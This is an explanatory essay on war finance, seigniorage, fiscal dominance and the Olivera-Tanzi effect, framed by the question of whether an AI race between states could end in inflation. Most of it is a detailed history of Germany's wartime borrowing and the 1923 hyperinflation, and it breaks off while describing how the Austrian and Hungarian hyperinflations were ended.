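# Would an AI race between states end in inflation? War finance, fiscal dominance and the capacity to govern

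## How states pay for emergencies

War finance is the economic study of how states pay for sudden, large increases in spending that ordinary revenue does not cover. Despite the name, it also covers pandemics, banking crises and arms races. In an emergency, a state can tax, borrow or create money, and many have done all three together. Creating money is the quickest to begin, and some governments have relied on it until the currency failed. The extreme result is hyperinflation, which the American economist Phillip Cagan defined as inflation that reaches 50 percent a month, enough to multiply prices about 130-fold in a year. It is rare and mostly modern. CORE Econ's *The sky's the limit*, a chapter of an economics textbook, dates the first recorded case to revolutionary France in 1795–96 and counts eight cases between 1920 and 1946, none from 1947 to 1984, and 18 from 1985 to 2024.

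A race between states for advanced artificial intelligence might push governments the same way. Some people in governments and AI companies see AI as a winner-take-all race, meaning one whose participants believe that the first to succeed gains a lasting and decisive advantage. A state that thinks it is fighting for survival may spend more than its taxes can pay for. But several things would have to happen before that belief ruined a currency. The race would have to be expensive relative to the whole economy. Governments, and not only companies, would have to pay for it, and they would have to print money when they could have taxed or borrowed. The inflation would then have to damage their governance capacity, meaning their ability to collect taxes, keep competent staff, enforce rules and keep commitments, including rules on AI. No study appears to model this whole chain. Some of the links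 are documented in history and the others are inferred, and telling them apart requires a little economics.

### The budget identity

A government's outlays in any year have to equal its receipts from all sources:

G + iB = T + ΔB + ΔM

Here G is spending on everything except interest, i the interest rate, B the debt outstanding at the start of the year, T tax revenue, ΔB new borrowing and ΔM newly created central-bank money. The difference G − T is the primary deficit. The equation is an accounting identity, so it holds for every government. A government that will not cut spending, cannot raise taxes and has run out of lenders must therefore either default or create money.

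John Maynard Keynes wrote in 1924 that "there is no such thing as an uncovered deficit." *Three World Wars* (Hall and Sargent 2021), which compares American finance in the two world wars and the pandemic, uses the passage as its epigraph. George Hall paraphrased the rest of it in a Macro Musings interview, *George Hall on the History of the U.S. National Debt*. The government takes real resources from the public and gives people one of three pieces of paper in return: a tax receipt, which they throw away; a bond, which they lock up; or a banknote, which they put in their wallets. One kind of paper can later turn into another. Hall's example is the American revolutionary army, which took farmers' pigs and left notes promising repayment. Many of the farmers concluded that they would not be repaid and that the notes were in effect tax receipts.

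Taxes openly raise money that governments never have to repay, but legislatures need time to pass them, and high rates discourage work and trade. Borrowing is faster and leaves the bill to later taxpayers, but it depends on lenders expecting repayment. If lenders hesitate, governments can turn to financial repression, which means using rules and pressure to make savers hold government debt at interest rates below those of a free market. Examples include capping the interest banks may offer depositors and ordering banks and insurers to hold government bonds.

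Monetary financing means paying for government spending with newly created central-bank money. The central bank buys government bonds and credits the seller's account. Economists call it fiscal dominance when the government's need for finance, rather than the goal of stable prices, determines what the central bank does. Hugh Rockoff, an economic historian of American wars, found that governments reach this point when neither higher taxes nor more borrowing looks feasible.

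Since 2008 the US Federal Reserve has paid interest on the deposits that commercial banks keep with it, so Hall and Sargent argue that economists should count money created in that form as interest-bearing debt. The overview *Inflation and public finances* cites estimates that, where central banks have bought bonds on a large scale, some 20 to 40 percent of government debt now in effect carries an overnight interest rate. In a future emergency, creating money this way would save the treasury much less than printing banknotes did, because the interest bill rises as soon as the central bank raises rates to fight inflation.

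### How the debt ratio moves

A debt of a trillion dollars means one thing to a large economy and another to a small one, so economists divide the identity by national output (GDP). To a close approximation this gives:

Δb = (r − g)·b + d − s

The change in the debt ratio b depends on the real interest rate r (the nominal rate minus inflation), the real growth rate g and, as shares of GDP, the primary deficit d and the revenue from money creation s.

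During a great emergency, the primary deficit d has the largest effect on the debt ratio. A primary deficit of 20 percent of GDP for four years adds about 80 percentage points to the ratio under any plausible r and g. Afterwards, r − g matters most. Suppose debt stands at 100 percent of GDP. With r at 4 percent and g at 2, the ratio climbs by two points a year even if the primary budget is balanced, and the government needs a primary surplus of 2 percent of GDP to hold it steady. With r at 1 percent and g at 3, the same government can run a primary deficit of 2 percent of GDP indefinitely without raising the ratio. Much of the dispute over whether deficits must end in inflation is about whether r is above or below g in a given country. That can change, because financial repression lowers r and fear of default or inflation raises it.

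### What money creation yields

Seigniorage is the real resources a government obtains by issuing money. In a steady state where output is constant and prices rise as fast as the money stock, people have to keep adding to their cash to preserve its purchasing power, and the government gets the goods they give up to do so. Its revenue is π·m, where π is the inflation rate and m is the real value of the money people hold. Inflation therefore works like a tax, with π as the rate and m as the base.

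The base shrinks as the rate goes up. Households facing high inflation hold less cash and more goods, as Econlib, an economics reference site, explains, and their buying pushes prices up further. Cagan gave this flight from money a simple form in 1956:

m = A·exp(−απ)

A is the real money people would hold with no inflation, and α measures how strongly they react to the inflation they expect. Steady-state revenue at inflation rate π is then π·A·exp(−απ). Its derivative with respect to π is A·exp(−απ)·(1 − απ), which is positive below π = 1/α and negative above it, so revenue peaks at 1/α. Suppose, with invented but plausible numbers, that A equals one month's GDP and α equals 5, with inflation measured per month. Inflation of 10 percent a month then brings in 6.1 percent of GDP, 20 percent a month brings in the maximum of 7.4 percent, and 40 percent a month brings in only 5.4 percent.

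Argentina came close to that pattern. In a World Bank paper, Kiguel and Neumeyer estimated that its government could collect at most about 7.5 percent of GDP through inflation in a steady state. Between June 1978 and April 1985, revenue rose with inflation up to about 18 percent a month, and inflation above 20 percent did not raise it further.

In Cagan's own data, governments in hyperinflations seemed to have printed well past the revenue peak, accepting more inflation for less revenue. One standard explanation is that people take time to revise their expectations, so a government that keeps printing faster can stay ahead of them for a while. Benati (2023), in *The Monetary Dynamics of Hyperinflation Reconsidered*, argues instead that the data never showed such a peak. Across 20 hyperinflations, from the French Revolution to Nicolás Maduro's Venezuela, faster money growth went with more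 seigniorage in nearly every case and at every level of inflation. Cagan's formula has a peak whatever value α takes, so an economist who fits it to data will always find one. Benati prefers a curve in which the logarithm of money holdings falls with the logarithm of inflation. Revenue then varies as π raised to the power 1 − b, where b is the elasticity of money demand, and it keeps rising as long as b is below 1. Estimates of b cluster around one half. Miller and Ndhlela report a compatible result for Zimbabwe, where they put the revenue-maximizing inflation rate at 108 to 118 percent a month, generally above actual inflation.

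On Cagan's curve, printing money faster eventually raises less revenue, but it is doubtful that hyperinflating governments experienced this. Returns diminish on both curves. With an elasticity of one half, a government has to quadruple inflation to double its revenue. In Cagan's model, if people foresee inflation correctly, prices explode only when the government tries to collect more than the maximum. Benati's version is more alarming in one way, because a large enough shock can tip the economy into runaway inflation even when a stable inflation rate would have raised the money.

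### The one-time gain from surprise

Inflation also helps governments by reducing the real value of their debt, a gain that has little to do with the stock of cash. A government that borrows 100 for a year at 3 percent interest will repay 103. If prices rise by 2 percent, as its lenders expect, that sum is worth 101 in today's money. If prices rise by 10 percent instead, it is worth 93.6, and the government gains a little over 7 at its lenders' expense. Lenders who now expect 10 percent inflation will ask for about 11 percent interest on the next loan, so the government can repeat the gain only if inflation exceeds expectations again. It gains nothing this way on debt that is indexed to prices or owed in foreign currency.

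Even moderate inflation can take large sums from holders of government debt. In *On the Mechanics of Fiscal Inflations*, Bassetto, Benzoni and Hall (2024) calculated that holders of US government debt lost between 2.7 and 4 percent of a year's GDP between December 2020 and December 2023, depending on assumptions about when the bonds fell due. Inflation averaged 5.6 percent a year over that period, whereas market prices had implied 1.5 percent. Most of the loss was in excess of what bond prices had implied for a one-in-twenty bad outcome. Because Americans and foreigners held mainly short-term debt, a short burst of inflation took more from them than the same rise in prices spread over many years would have.

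### Unpleasant arithmetic

A central bank may not be able to prevent inflation just by refusing to print money, as Sargent and Wallace (1981) showed in *Some Unpleasant Monetarist Arithmetic*. Their argument depends on several assumptions. The treasury moves first and fixes its spending and taxes permanently, and the central bank has to adapt. The real interest rate r is constant and higher than the growth rate g, and the price level follows the quantity of money. They also assume that people correctly foresee the consequences of policy, that the government never defaults, and that the public will hold only a limited amount of debt.

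Tight money can lower inflation now but raise it later if the government keeps running deficits. Take a country with debt of 50 percent of GDP, a permanent primary deficit of 2 percent of GDP and an interest rate two points above its growth rate. The central bank can hold the debt ratio steady from the start by supplying seigniorage of 3 percent of GDP a year, 2 to cover the deficit and 1 to offset the growth of the debt. If it fights inflation for ten years and supplies nothing, the treasury borrows the difference and the debt ratio reaches 83 percent with interest. Once the public will hold no more debt, the central bank has to supply 3.7 percent of GDP a year to stabilize the ratio. After twenty years, the debt ratio would be 123 percent and the required seigniorage 4.5 percent of GDP a year.

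Sargent and Wallace also described a case in which tight money raises inflation immediately, because people who expect the later inflation already hold less money. *Recalculating Sargent and Wallace's Unpleasant Arithmetic using Interest Rates* (Werning 2021) treats the whole model as a problem in taxing money. A government that lowers the tax in some years must raise it in others, which produces the basic trade-off between inflation now and inflation later. The immediate rise in inflation depends on the economy being past the peak of the revenue curve. If Benati is right that hyperinflating economies never crossed such a peak, this case matters much less in practice, but the basic trade-off still holds.

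A different objection concerns the interest rate. Darby (1984), in *Some Pleasant Monetarist Arithmetic*, replied that the after-tax real yield on US government bonds was well below the growth rate, except in brief spells of disinflation. Under those conditions the debt ratio stabilises on its own, so Darby concluded that nothing forces the central bank to print money. Dotsey (1996), in *Some Not-So-Unpleasant Monetarist Arithmetic*, fitted a fuller model to the American economy and found the effect small.

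These replies are convincing for deficits of ordinary size. With growth two points above the interest rate, a permanent primary deficit of 2 percent of GDP leads to a debt of 100 percent, which many countries carry. A permanent deficit of 10 percent leads to 500 percent, and lenders seem unlikely to hold that much at an unchanged rate. The outcome also depends on whether the treasury or the central bank gives way. Most rich countries later made their central banks independent, which Werning judges "may largely overcome these challenges, at least for now." But that independence rests on laws that a government can change in an emergency.

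The fiscal theory of the price level ties prices more directly to budgets. It holds that the real value of government money and bonds, (M + B)/P, equals the present value of all future primary surpluses plus seigniorage. If the government spends heavily and nobody expects taxes to follow, that present value falls, and the price level P has to rise until the two sides match. In the model of Bassetto and colleagues, prices can rise in one jump or through years of higher inflation. The money stock grows along with prices over time in both cases, so they see the theory as compatible with the older view that inflation comes from money. The main objection, which the economist Willem Buiter pressed hardest, is that the equation is a budget constraint, which a government must meet at any price level by raising taxes, cutting spending or defaulting. It cannot simply assume that prices will adjust.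 Defenders answer that a government borrowing in its own currency promises to repay only money, which it can always create. Hall and Sargent doubt that the public foresees the whole path of future budgets, as the theory assumes, because the people who started the world wars did not anticipate their fiscal consequences. They keep only the theory's budget identity.

### When borrowing is the right answer

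Wartime deficits can still be reasonable, and *On the Determination of the Public Debt* (Barro 1979) gives the standard argument for them. Taxes cost the economy more than they bring in, because they are costly to collect and discourage activity, and this extra cost grows faster than the tax rate. If it grows with the square of the rate, two years at 20 percent cost 800 units (400 each), while a year at 10 percent followed by a year at 30 percent costs 1,000. The cheapest way to raise a given sum over time is therefore to keep the tax rate steady and borrow to cover temporary increases in spending, which economists call tax smoothing.

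How much a government should borrow depends on how long it expects the emergency to last. In Barro's example, with a real interest rate of 5 percent and growth of 3.5 percent, the government borrows 97 percent of the extra spending for a surge it expects to last two years and 93 percent for one of five years. The share is still 75 percent for a surge of twenty years, and it approaches zero as the surge becomes permanent. Hall and Sargent (2020), in *Debt and Taxes in Eight U.S. Wars and Two Insurrections*, describe the two extremes. A dollar of temporary spending adds a dollar to the debt and raises taxes only by enough to pay the interest, about four cents a year in their example. A permanent spending increase of a dollar a year raises taxes by a dollar a year and adds nothing to the debt.

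Permanent spending is treated differently because there is no later year of lower spending to shift the tax into. Suppose a government permanently raises spending by 5 percent of GDP and borrows to cover it for the first ten years, with the interest rate on its debt two points above the growth rate. Its debt ratio rises by about 55 points, and it then has to raise taxes by 6.1 percent of GDP, when 5 percent would have been enough if it had raised them at the start.

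Albert Gallatin, the US Treasury secretary, set out the rule in 1807, before economists proved it. He advised that wartime taxes should cover peacetime spending plus the interest on old and new loans, and that loans should cover the rest. Britain financed its wars with deficits from the late 1600s to the First World War, and *Notes on Optimal Debt Management* (Barro 1999) treats this as the classic case. The United States followed the rule less closely. Hall and Sargent find that taxes rose by much less than spending in most of the eight wars they studied, but only the Civil War came close to the split the model recommends for a purely temporary surge in spending.

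Barro's model makes assumptions that may not hold in a real emergency. It assumes that public borrowing does not crowd out private investment; if it does, the case for taxing at once gets stronger. It also takes future spending as known. A government in a race has to guess, and if it expects the race to end within a few years, it will borrow nearly all the money it needs. If the race continues, it will have financed a permanent expense as if it were a short war. Finally, the model has taxpayers repay bondholders in full. Robert Lucas and Nancy Stokey developed an alternative in 1983 in which bondholders bear the risk, taking losses during the war and earning unusually high returns in peacetime. Hall describes this in Macro Musings as an insurance contract, and cites the American Civil War, when the government let inflation reduce the real value of its bonds and then spent about fifteen years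 bringing prices back down. Lenders accept such terms only if they trust the government to deliver the higher peacetime returns.

### How inflation erodes taxes

The budget identity treats taxes and money creation as separate sources of revenue, but at high inflation, money creation reduces the real value of tax revenue. Taxpayers pay some time after they incur the tax, and if prices rise in between, the treasury collects money that buys less. Economists call this loss the Olivera-Tanzi effect, after Julio Olivera and Vito Tanzi. At inflation of 50 percent a month, a tax paid two months later is worth 1/(1.5 × 1.5), or 44 percent, of its assessed value. *Inflation and public finances* calculates that with the same lag, the treasury loses 17 percent of the tax's value at monthly inflation of 10 percent and 31 percent at 20 percent. At those rates, an income tax that people pay in March for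 the previous calendar year loses 53 and 74 percent.

At low rates, inflation has the opposite effect. Rising wages push people into higher tax brackets, and sales tax revenue rises immediately with prices. In Britain between 1979 and 1983, prices rose by 42 percent and income tax revenue by 51 percent, with hardly any real growth. The gain fades as pensions, public wages and interest payments catch up. A finance ministry may therefore find inflation encouraging at first.

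Tanzi (1978), in *Inflation, Real Tax Revenue, and the Case for Inflationary Finance*, pointed out that earlier work on seigniorage had assumed that inflation leaves real tax revenue alone. The difference this makes shows up if one takes the invented economy from the Cagan example and gives it taxes of 15 percent of GDP, all paid two months late:

| Monthly inflation | Seigniorage (% of GDP) | Tax revenue lost (% of GDP) | Net gain (% of GDP) |
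|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.9 | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| 10% | 6.1 | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| 20% | 7.4 | 4.6 | 2.8 |
| 40% | 5.4 | 7.3 | −1.9 |
| 50% | 4.1 | 8.3 | −4.2 |

Counting the losses lowers the most profitable inflation rate from 20 percent a month to about 12, and cuts the most the government can gain to less than half of what the seigniorage column alone shows. Using Benati's curve instead would make seigniorage decline more gently but would not reduce the losses. By 40 percent a month, printing money leaves the government poorer than if it had printed none. Its deficit is then larger than the one it set out to cover, and if it still cannot tax or borrow, it has to print more.

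## Germany's war debts and hyperinflation, 1914–1923

Germany went to war in August 1914 with a financial plan that its officials had drawn up in 1891. 1914-1918-Online's *War Finance and Monetary Consequences* explains that the budget rule behind the plan required taxes to cover ordinary spending but let the central government, known as the Reich, borrow for investments because later generations would benefit from them. The planners treated war as such an investment, assuming that later generations would benefit from a successful war and could therefore help pay for it.

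The Reich first borrowed from the Reichsbank, the central bank, by selling it short-term bills at a discount, which the bank bought with new money. Every spring and autumn, the Reich then sold long-term war bonds to the public and used the proceeds to pay off the bills. As long as people bought enough bonds, the new money flowed back and savers paid for the war. When they bought too few, bills piled up at the Reichsbank and the new money stayed in circulation.

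Laws of 4 August 1914 let the Reichsbank back its notes with government bills and ended the right to exchange those notes for gold. The bank still had to keep a reserve of one mark for every three marks of notes. But the Reich also opened loan bureaus, which lent their own paper notes to firms, states and towns, and the Reichsbank could count these notes in its reserve as if they were gold. When officials planned the bureaus, the Reichsbank's president warned that their notes might cause inflation, but the others overruled him. In November 1918 the bank could still report a reserve of 34 percent, though Gross (2014), in *War Finance (Germany)*, calculated that gold covered only 8 percent of the paper in circulation.

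### Why the Reich did not tax

Germany was a federation of 25 states, and the states kept the income tax for themselves. Direct taxes brought in only 14 percent of the Reich's pre-war revenue, by Gross's figures, and most of the rest came from tariffs and taxes on consumption. The Social Democrats opposed higher taxes on consumption, and the states opposed a national income tax. Borrowing let the government avoid both disputes during the war, when the parties had agreed to suspend their quarrels.

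The government also expected the war to be short and the loser to pay for it, as France had paid Germany 4 billion marks after the war of 1870–71. Yolusever (2025), in *Financing War*, traces the preference for borrowing to this belief in a quick victory. That fits August 1914, but Germany's leaders did not hold the belief for long. The German advance failed at the Marne early in September, and later that month Rudolf Havenstein, the Reichsbank's president, told its supervisory committee to expect a long war but saw no reason to change how it was financed.

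In August 1915 Karl Helfferich, the treasury secretary, promised parliament that the defeated enemies would pay off the debt. Hardach (2014), in *Money for Armageddon*, cites the record of a secret conference a month earlier, at which Helfferich told the states' finance ministers that the debt might reach 60 billion marks by the end of the war, that reparations would not cover it, and that he had no plan for repaying it. The ministers agreed to keep the problem secret. Hardach reads the August speech as propaganda, although historians have usually taken it as a statement of policy.

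Parliament did raise taxes in the summer of 1916, when interest on the war debt threatened to unbalance the ordinary budget. It taxed war profits, sales, coal, rail transport and many drinks. The coal and railway taxes offset some of their own revenue by raising the prices that the government paid for supplies. The budget appeared to follow Gallatin's rule that wartime taxes should cover peacetime spending plus interest. But the Reich had moved all military spending, about 90 percent of its budget in 1913, into the part that it financed with loans. Its taxes covered interest and civil administration, while it borrowed even for what a peacetime army would have cost.

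### From bonds to bills

The Reich's spending rose from 3 billion marks in the last fiscal year before the war to 52 billion in 1917–18. At the 1917–18 rate, the 240 million marks in gold it had set aside for mobilization would have lasted less than two days.

The first four war loans, sold as bonds up to March 1916, raised more than the Reich needed to pay off its treasury bills. From September 1916 the loans raised too little, as a new armaments drive called the Hindenburg Programme pushed up spending. The number of subscriptions peaked at 7.1 million in March 1917, in a country of some 14 million households, and fell to 2.7 million for the ninth and last loan in September 1918. Much of the money came from the rich, with 0.2 percent of subscriptions supplying 44 percent of it.

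Hardach gives more weight to a loss of confidence in the government than to other explanations for the shrinking demand for war bonds. People who thought the war was nearly over may also have wanted cash ready for peacetime, but they could already borrow against the bonds or use them to pay the war profits tax. By March 1917 the Reichsbank no longer relied on reparations in its advertising and instead told savers that Germany's national wealth guaranteed the bonds.

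The Reich spent 159 billion marks between April 1914 and March 1919. Taxes and other regular income covered 13 percent of this, and borrowing covered the other 87 percent. In December 1918 the Reich owed 135 billion marks: 80 billion in mainly long-term debt, 28 billion in bills on the money market, and 27 billion in bills held by the Reichsbank. If wartime borrowing was divided in the same proportions, long-term debt paid for about 52 percent of all spending and short-term debt for about 35 percent, with the Reichsbank supplying nearly half of the short-term debt.

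Britain also borrowed most of what it spent. The following figures come from Gross:

| | Germany | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Share of war costs paid from taxes | 13.9% | 18.2% |
| Deficit as a share of government spending, 1918 | 93.8% | 69.2% |
| Short-term share of war debt, after March 1915 | 32% | 18% |
| Growth of currency in circulation during the war | 599% | 91% |

The usual account, that Britain paid for the war with taxes and Germany with loans, overstates the gap in taxation between them. British revenue rose from £198 million to £889 million a year, according to 1914-1918-Online's *War Finance (Great Britain and Ireland)*, and paid for 28 percent of all British government spending from April 1914 to March 1919. But that share includes peacetime revenue and spending. Subtracting the last pre-war year's amounts from each war year's lowers it to about 20 percent, close to Gross's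 figure.

The larger difference was in who held the short-term debt. London had a deep money market, where banks and firms bought treasury bills with money that already existed. Berlin's market was younger, so more of the bills ended up at the Reichsbank. The size of this difference is uncertain, because the economic historian Albrecht Ritschl puts the short-term share of German debt in 1918 at only 15 percent. Before the United States entered the war, American lenders also supplied over $2 billion to Britain, France and their allies, and at most $35 million to Germany's side. The French case suggests that wartime borrowing alone does not explain hyperinflation. France's deficits were at least 80 percent of spending from 1916 to 1918 and its currency in circulation grew by 386 percent, yet it had no hyperinflation.

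### The republic's deficits

Between 1913 and the armistice, Germany's money supply more than quadrupled and real output fell by about a quarter, which left Germans with a lot of money and little to spend it on. But price controls and rationing had held wholesale prices to 2.3 times their pre-war level, so much of the inflation was still to come.

The republic that replaced the monarchy in November 1918 had to pay pensions to disabled soldiers, widows and orphans, help industry return to civilian production and service the war debt. Hardach cites an estimate that balancing the budget at all levels of government would have required taxes of 35 percent of national income, against about 15 percent before the war. This would have been a steep increase, though the war had absorbed more than half of national output in 1917. Unstable governments that faced revolts from left and right did not try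 to raise taxes that far. Inflation gave them revenue without a vote, reduced the real value of the debt and kept people in work.

Matthias Erzberger, who became finance minister in June 1919, made the most serious attempt at an alternative. Within nine months he had moved the income tax from the states to the Reich, created a national tax administration, set a top income tax rate of 60 percent and imposed a one-off levy on wealth. For a while these reforms seemed to be enough. Wholesale prices, which had risen by 57 percent in January 1920 alone, levelled off in March and were lower in May 1921 than in February 1920. Part of the credit belongs to foreign investors, who were buying marks because they expected the currency to recover.

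Under the reform, further inflation favoured businesses and the wealthy over workers. From 1920 employers deducted income tax from wages, so workers paid promptly. Businesses and the wealthy paid on assessment, often many months later, when inflation had reduced the value of their payments (the Olivera-Tanzi effect). They could also spread the wealth levy over decades. Erzberger resigned in March 1920, after a libel case against Helfferich, by then his fiercest critic, had damaged his reputation. Nationalists murdered him the following year.

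By then Germany also owed reparations to the victors. The Treaty of Versailles made it liable for war damage but left an inter-Allied commission to set the sum, according to 1914-1918-Online's *Post-war Economies (Germany)*. In May 1921 the Allies demanded 132 billion gold marks, though few experts expected them to collect the full amount, and set annual payments of 2 billion gold marks plus 26 percent of the value of German exports. Germany had to pay in gold, foreign currency or goods, so inflation could not reduce this debt as it had reduced the real value of the war bonds.

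*The Ends of Four Big Inflations* (Sargent 1982) reprints monthly wholesale prices from 1914 and monthly exchange rates from 1920. Before the war a dollar cost 4.2 marks.

| Month | Wholesale prices (1913 = 100) | Marks per dollar (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| November 1918 | 234 | 7.4 |
| February 1920 | 1,690 | 95 |
| May 1921 | 1,310 | 61 |
| July 1922 | 10,160 | 500 |
| January 1923 | 278,500 | 14,000 |
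| July 1923 | 7.5 million | 330,000 |
| November 1923 | 73 trillion | 2.3 trillion |

(The dollar figure for November 1918 is the official Berlin rate, which Hardach reports.)

Prices began to rise again in the summer of 1921. In June 1922 a committee of international bankers declined to arrange a loan for Germany, and nationalists murdered the foreign minister, Walther Rathenau. In August wholesale prices rose by 89 percent, well above Cagan's threshold for hyperinflation.

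The Reichsbank had been legally independent of the government since May 1922, but this made no practical difference. Havenstein had warned repeatedly since 1919 that short-term government debt was driving the inflation, but he felt obliged to support the government and went on buying its bills. The bank also lent to private firms at interest rates far below inflation, which in Sargent's view amounted to giving them money.

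### The Ruhr

In January 1923, after Germany had fallen behind on deliveries of timber and coal, French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr, its main coal and steel district. The German government told residents to refuse all cooperation, a policy known as passive resistance, and funded its support for striking workers by selling bills to the Reichsbank. It also lost much of the district's tax revenue and had to import coal to replace what the Ruhr no longer supplied. An index of production per head that Sargent reprints fell from 86 in 1922 to 54 in 1923.

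By October 1923 the Reich was paying for virtually all its spending with new notes. Wholesale prices rose almost 300-fold that month, and more than 99 percent of the Reichsbank notes outstanding at the end of the month had entered circulation within the previous 30 days. Even in December, after prices had stopped rising, taxes covered only 47 percent of spending.

The government had called off passive resistance on 26 September. Prices rose for two more months, until a new currency, the Rentenmark, and strict limits on lending to the government ended the inflation.

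### Deficits or reparations?

Contemporaries disagreed about why the mark was falling, and historians later took up the same argument. British representatives on the Reparations Commission blamed the Reich's budget deficits, which the Reichsbank covered by printing money, driving up prices and the dollar rate. Helfferich and many German bankers blamed reparations, which they said forced Germany to sell marks for foreign currency. In their account, the falling mark raised the price of imports, wages and government costs rose after them, and the Reichsbank had to print money so that people could pay the higher prices.

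The order of events seems at first to support Helfferich. Between May and November 1921 the price of a dollar rose about fourfold, while wholesale prices rose 2.6-fold. Prices also rose faster than the money stock, which seems odd if printing caused the inflation. Sargent finds that between January 1922 and July 1923 prices rose by a factor of 2,038, and Reichsbank notes by a factor of only 378.

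But both patterns would also appear if people expected more deficits. Currency traders react to news within hours, whereas shopkeepers and wage negotiators take longer. The flight from money that Cagan described would also make prices rise faster than the supply of notes. Webb (2009), in *Fiscal News and Inflationary Expectations in Germany after World War I*, attributes the inflation to the government's existing debt and to the debt people expected it to take on. On this reading, the reparations demand of May 1921 hurt the mark before Germany had paid much of it, partly by changing what people expected of future budgets.

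The spring of 1923 provides a better test. From February the Reichsbank sold gold and foreign currency to support the mark, while the treasury went on selling it bills to pay for resistance in the Ruhr. Wholesale prices fell by 17 percent in March and barely rose in April. Supporting the exchange rate slowed inflation for a few weeks, as Helfferich's theory predicts, but the Reichsbank could not keep doing so while the deficit remained. The mark fell in the second half of April, and prices rose by 57 percent in May and 137 percent in June. Inflation stopped in November, when the Reichsbank stopped discounting treasury bills, months before the Allies agreed to an easier schedule of reparations in the Dawes Plan of 1924.

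This evidence supports the view that deficits and money creation drove the inflation. It does not rule out reparations as a cause, because they made up a large part of the deficits. Sargent concludes from the Reich's accounts that without reparations the budget would not have been badly out of balance in 1920, 1921 and 1922. He adds that uncertainty about the final bill threatened the currency throughout.

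Historians still dispute why the Reich did not raise taxes to pay, and Gross sets out their positions. The economic historian Barry Eichengreen holds reparations ultimately responsible for the inflation. Gerald Feldman, a historian of the period, thinks they discouraged governments from stabilizing, since any surplus would have gone abroad. Niall Ferguson argues that Germany could have paid, because its debt burden in 1921 was slightly lower than Britain's relative to GDP. He thinks German leaders deliberately ran deficits to persuade the Allies that reparations were unworkable. All three trace the hyperinflation to the years after 1918, as does Hardach, who calls the policy a deliberate choice.

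### What happened to the state

Inflation cut officials' real pay, especially that of senior officials. In the early 1920s, senior officials' salaries bought well under half of what they had bought in 1913, while the lowest grades lost far less. The Reich revised its pay scales more and more often, and by the late summer of 1923 it revised them every week. Officials had to keep recalculating salaries, fees, fares and fines on top of their normal work. The Reichsbank's staff grew from 13,316 to 22,909 during 1923.

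Tax offices had a hopeless task, because inflation reduced the real value of a tax bill with every week the taxpayer delayed. Wage earners could not delay, since their employers deducted the tax, and they carried a growing share of the burden. Erzberger's income tax, which had steep top rates, became largely a tax on wages.

The Reich also lost control of the currency. The Reichsbank could not print notes fast enough for firms to pay wages, so thousands of towns, districts and companies printed emergency money (*Notgeld*), some with permission and some without. By the autumn of 1923 some issuers tied their notes to gold or the dollar because people no longer trusted the mark. Foreign money also circulated. According to a rough estimate that Sargent cites, in October it was worth at least as much as all Reichsbank notes in circulation, and perhaps several times as much. Every transaction in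 dollars or local notes reduced the amount the Reich could raise by printing.

Parliament gave up much of its role in economic policy. On 13 October 1923, with the two-thirds majority that the constitution required, it passed an enabling act that let Gustav Stresemann's government issue decrees on financial, economic and social matters, even where they infringed basic rights. Two days later the government used these powers to found the bank that issued the Rentenmark. The act lapsed early in November when the Social Democrats left the coalition. That autumn President Friedrich Ebert also declared a state of emergency, the army removed the elected government of Saxony, and Adolf Hitler attempted a coup in Munich.

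Inflation was only partly to blame for all of this. The occupation of the Ruhr would have caused a crisis even if the mark had been stable, and parliament had already granted sweeping economic powers in August 1914, when the mark was sound. The state was also still able to design and carry out a currency reform in autumn 1923. Hardach reports that some economic historians regard the earlier inflation as the lesser evil, because it supported employment in the republic's first years and spared Germany the world slump of 1920–21. That defence is hard to extend to 1923, when production collapsed and money creation no longer paid for a functioning administration.

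### Victory or defeat

The German government planned to make the loser pay for the whole war, but its belief in victory probably does not by itself explain the ruin of the mark. At the secret conference of July 1915, Helfferich still expected Germany to win. He did not expect victory to pay off the debt, and he was probably right. The 4 billion marks that Germany took from France after 1871 would have covered 3 percent of what the Reich owed in December 1918. A victorious Germany would still have had to choose between high taxes, default and inflation. France won and spent heavily on reconstruction in the hope that Germany would pay, and by 1926 the franc had lost about four-fifths of its pre-war value.

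Defeat made the choice much harder by bringing a revolution, a reparations bill in gold and, eventually, foreign troops in the Ruhr. But it did not make hyperinflation inevitable either. Prices were steady for more than a year after the spring of 1920, when Germany had already lost the war and signed the Treaty of Versailles.

The promise of victory probably did the most harm by giving the government an excuse to put off a national income tax. Helfferich could have asked for one in 1915, when the states' ministers had just learned how large the debt would be and the public was still buying bonds. Erzberger had to build the tax system four years later, with a far larger debt and a much weaker government.

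## How four hyperinflations were stopped, 1922–1924

The four hyperinflations ended when prices stopped rising in Austria in September 1922, in Germany in late November 1923, in Poland in January 1924 and in Hungary in March 1924. Thomas Sargent compared them in a 1982 study because he thought they were relevant to a debate about the United States. American inflation had been rising since the mid-1960s, and many economists believed it had its own momentum. They reasoned that firms and workers expected prices to keep rising as before, so tight policy would mostly destroy jobs. A widely cited estimate put the cost of lowering inflation by one percentage point at $220 billion of annual output, when the economy produced $2,500 billion a year.

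Sargent thought people expected inflation because they expected the government to keep running deficits and printing money to cover them. If a government changed its whole way of setting deficits, and bound itself firmly enough for people to believe it, inflation should stop quickly with only modest losses of output and jobs. He called this a change of regime, and thought a single tight budget would not have the same effect if it looked temporary. To look for changes of regime, he compared monthly prices, exchange rates and central-bank balance sheets with each country's budgets and laws. He also included Czechoslovakia for comparison, as a neighbour that had avoided hyperinflation. He ran no formal statistical test.

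His price series do show sudden stops. The table sets each country's index to 100 in the month when the rapid rise ended.

| Country | Month set to 100 | Three months earlier | Three months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | September 1922 | 17 | 87 |
| Germany | December 1923 | 0.002 | 96 |
| Poland | January 1924 | 11 | 100 |
| Hungary | March 1924 | 34 | 106 |

A year after the hyperinflations ended, prices in Austria, Germany and Hungary were still within 5 percent of the level at which they had stopped rising. Inflation returned in Poland, but in a milder form.

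### Austria and Hungary

Post-war Austria was a small remnant of an empire, and its government still paid many imperial officials whom the other successor states did not want. Its deficits typically exceeded half of its spending. It abolished costly food subsidies in late 1921, and a British loan steadied the crown for a month in March 1922, but neither measure stopped the inflation. In August the Austrian minister in London warned the Allies that without help no government could keep running the state.

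The League of Nations then opened serious negotiations. *Stopping Hyperinflations Past and Present* (Dornbusch and Fischer, 1986) dates the end of the crown's fall to 25 August and the peak in prices to 15 September. Austria signed the agreements only in October. Under them, Britain, France, Italy and Czechoslovakia guaranteed a loan of 650 million gold crowns. In return, Austria promised to end its large deficits and accepted a commissioner-general, whom the League appointed to monitor its finances.

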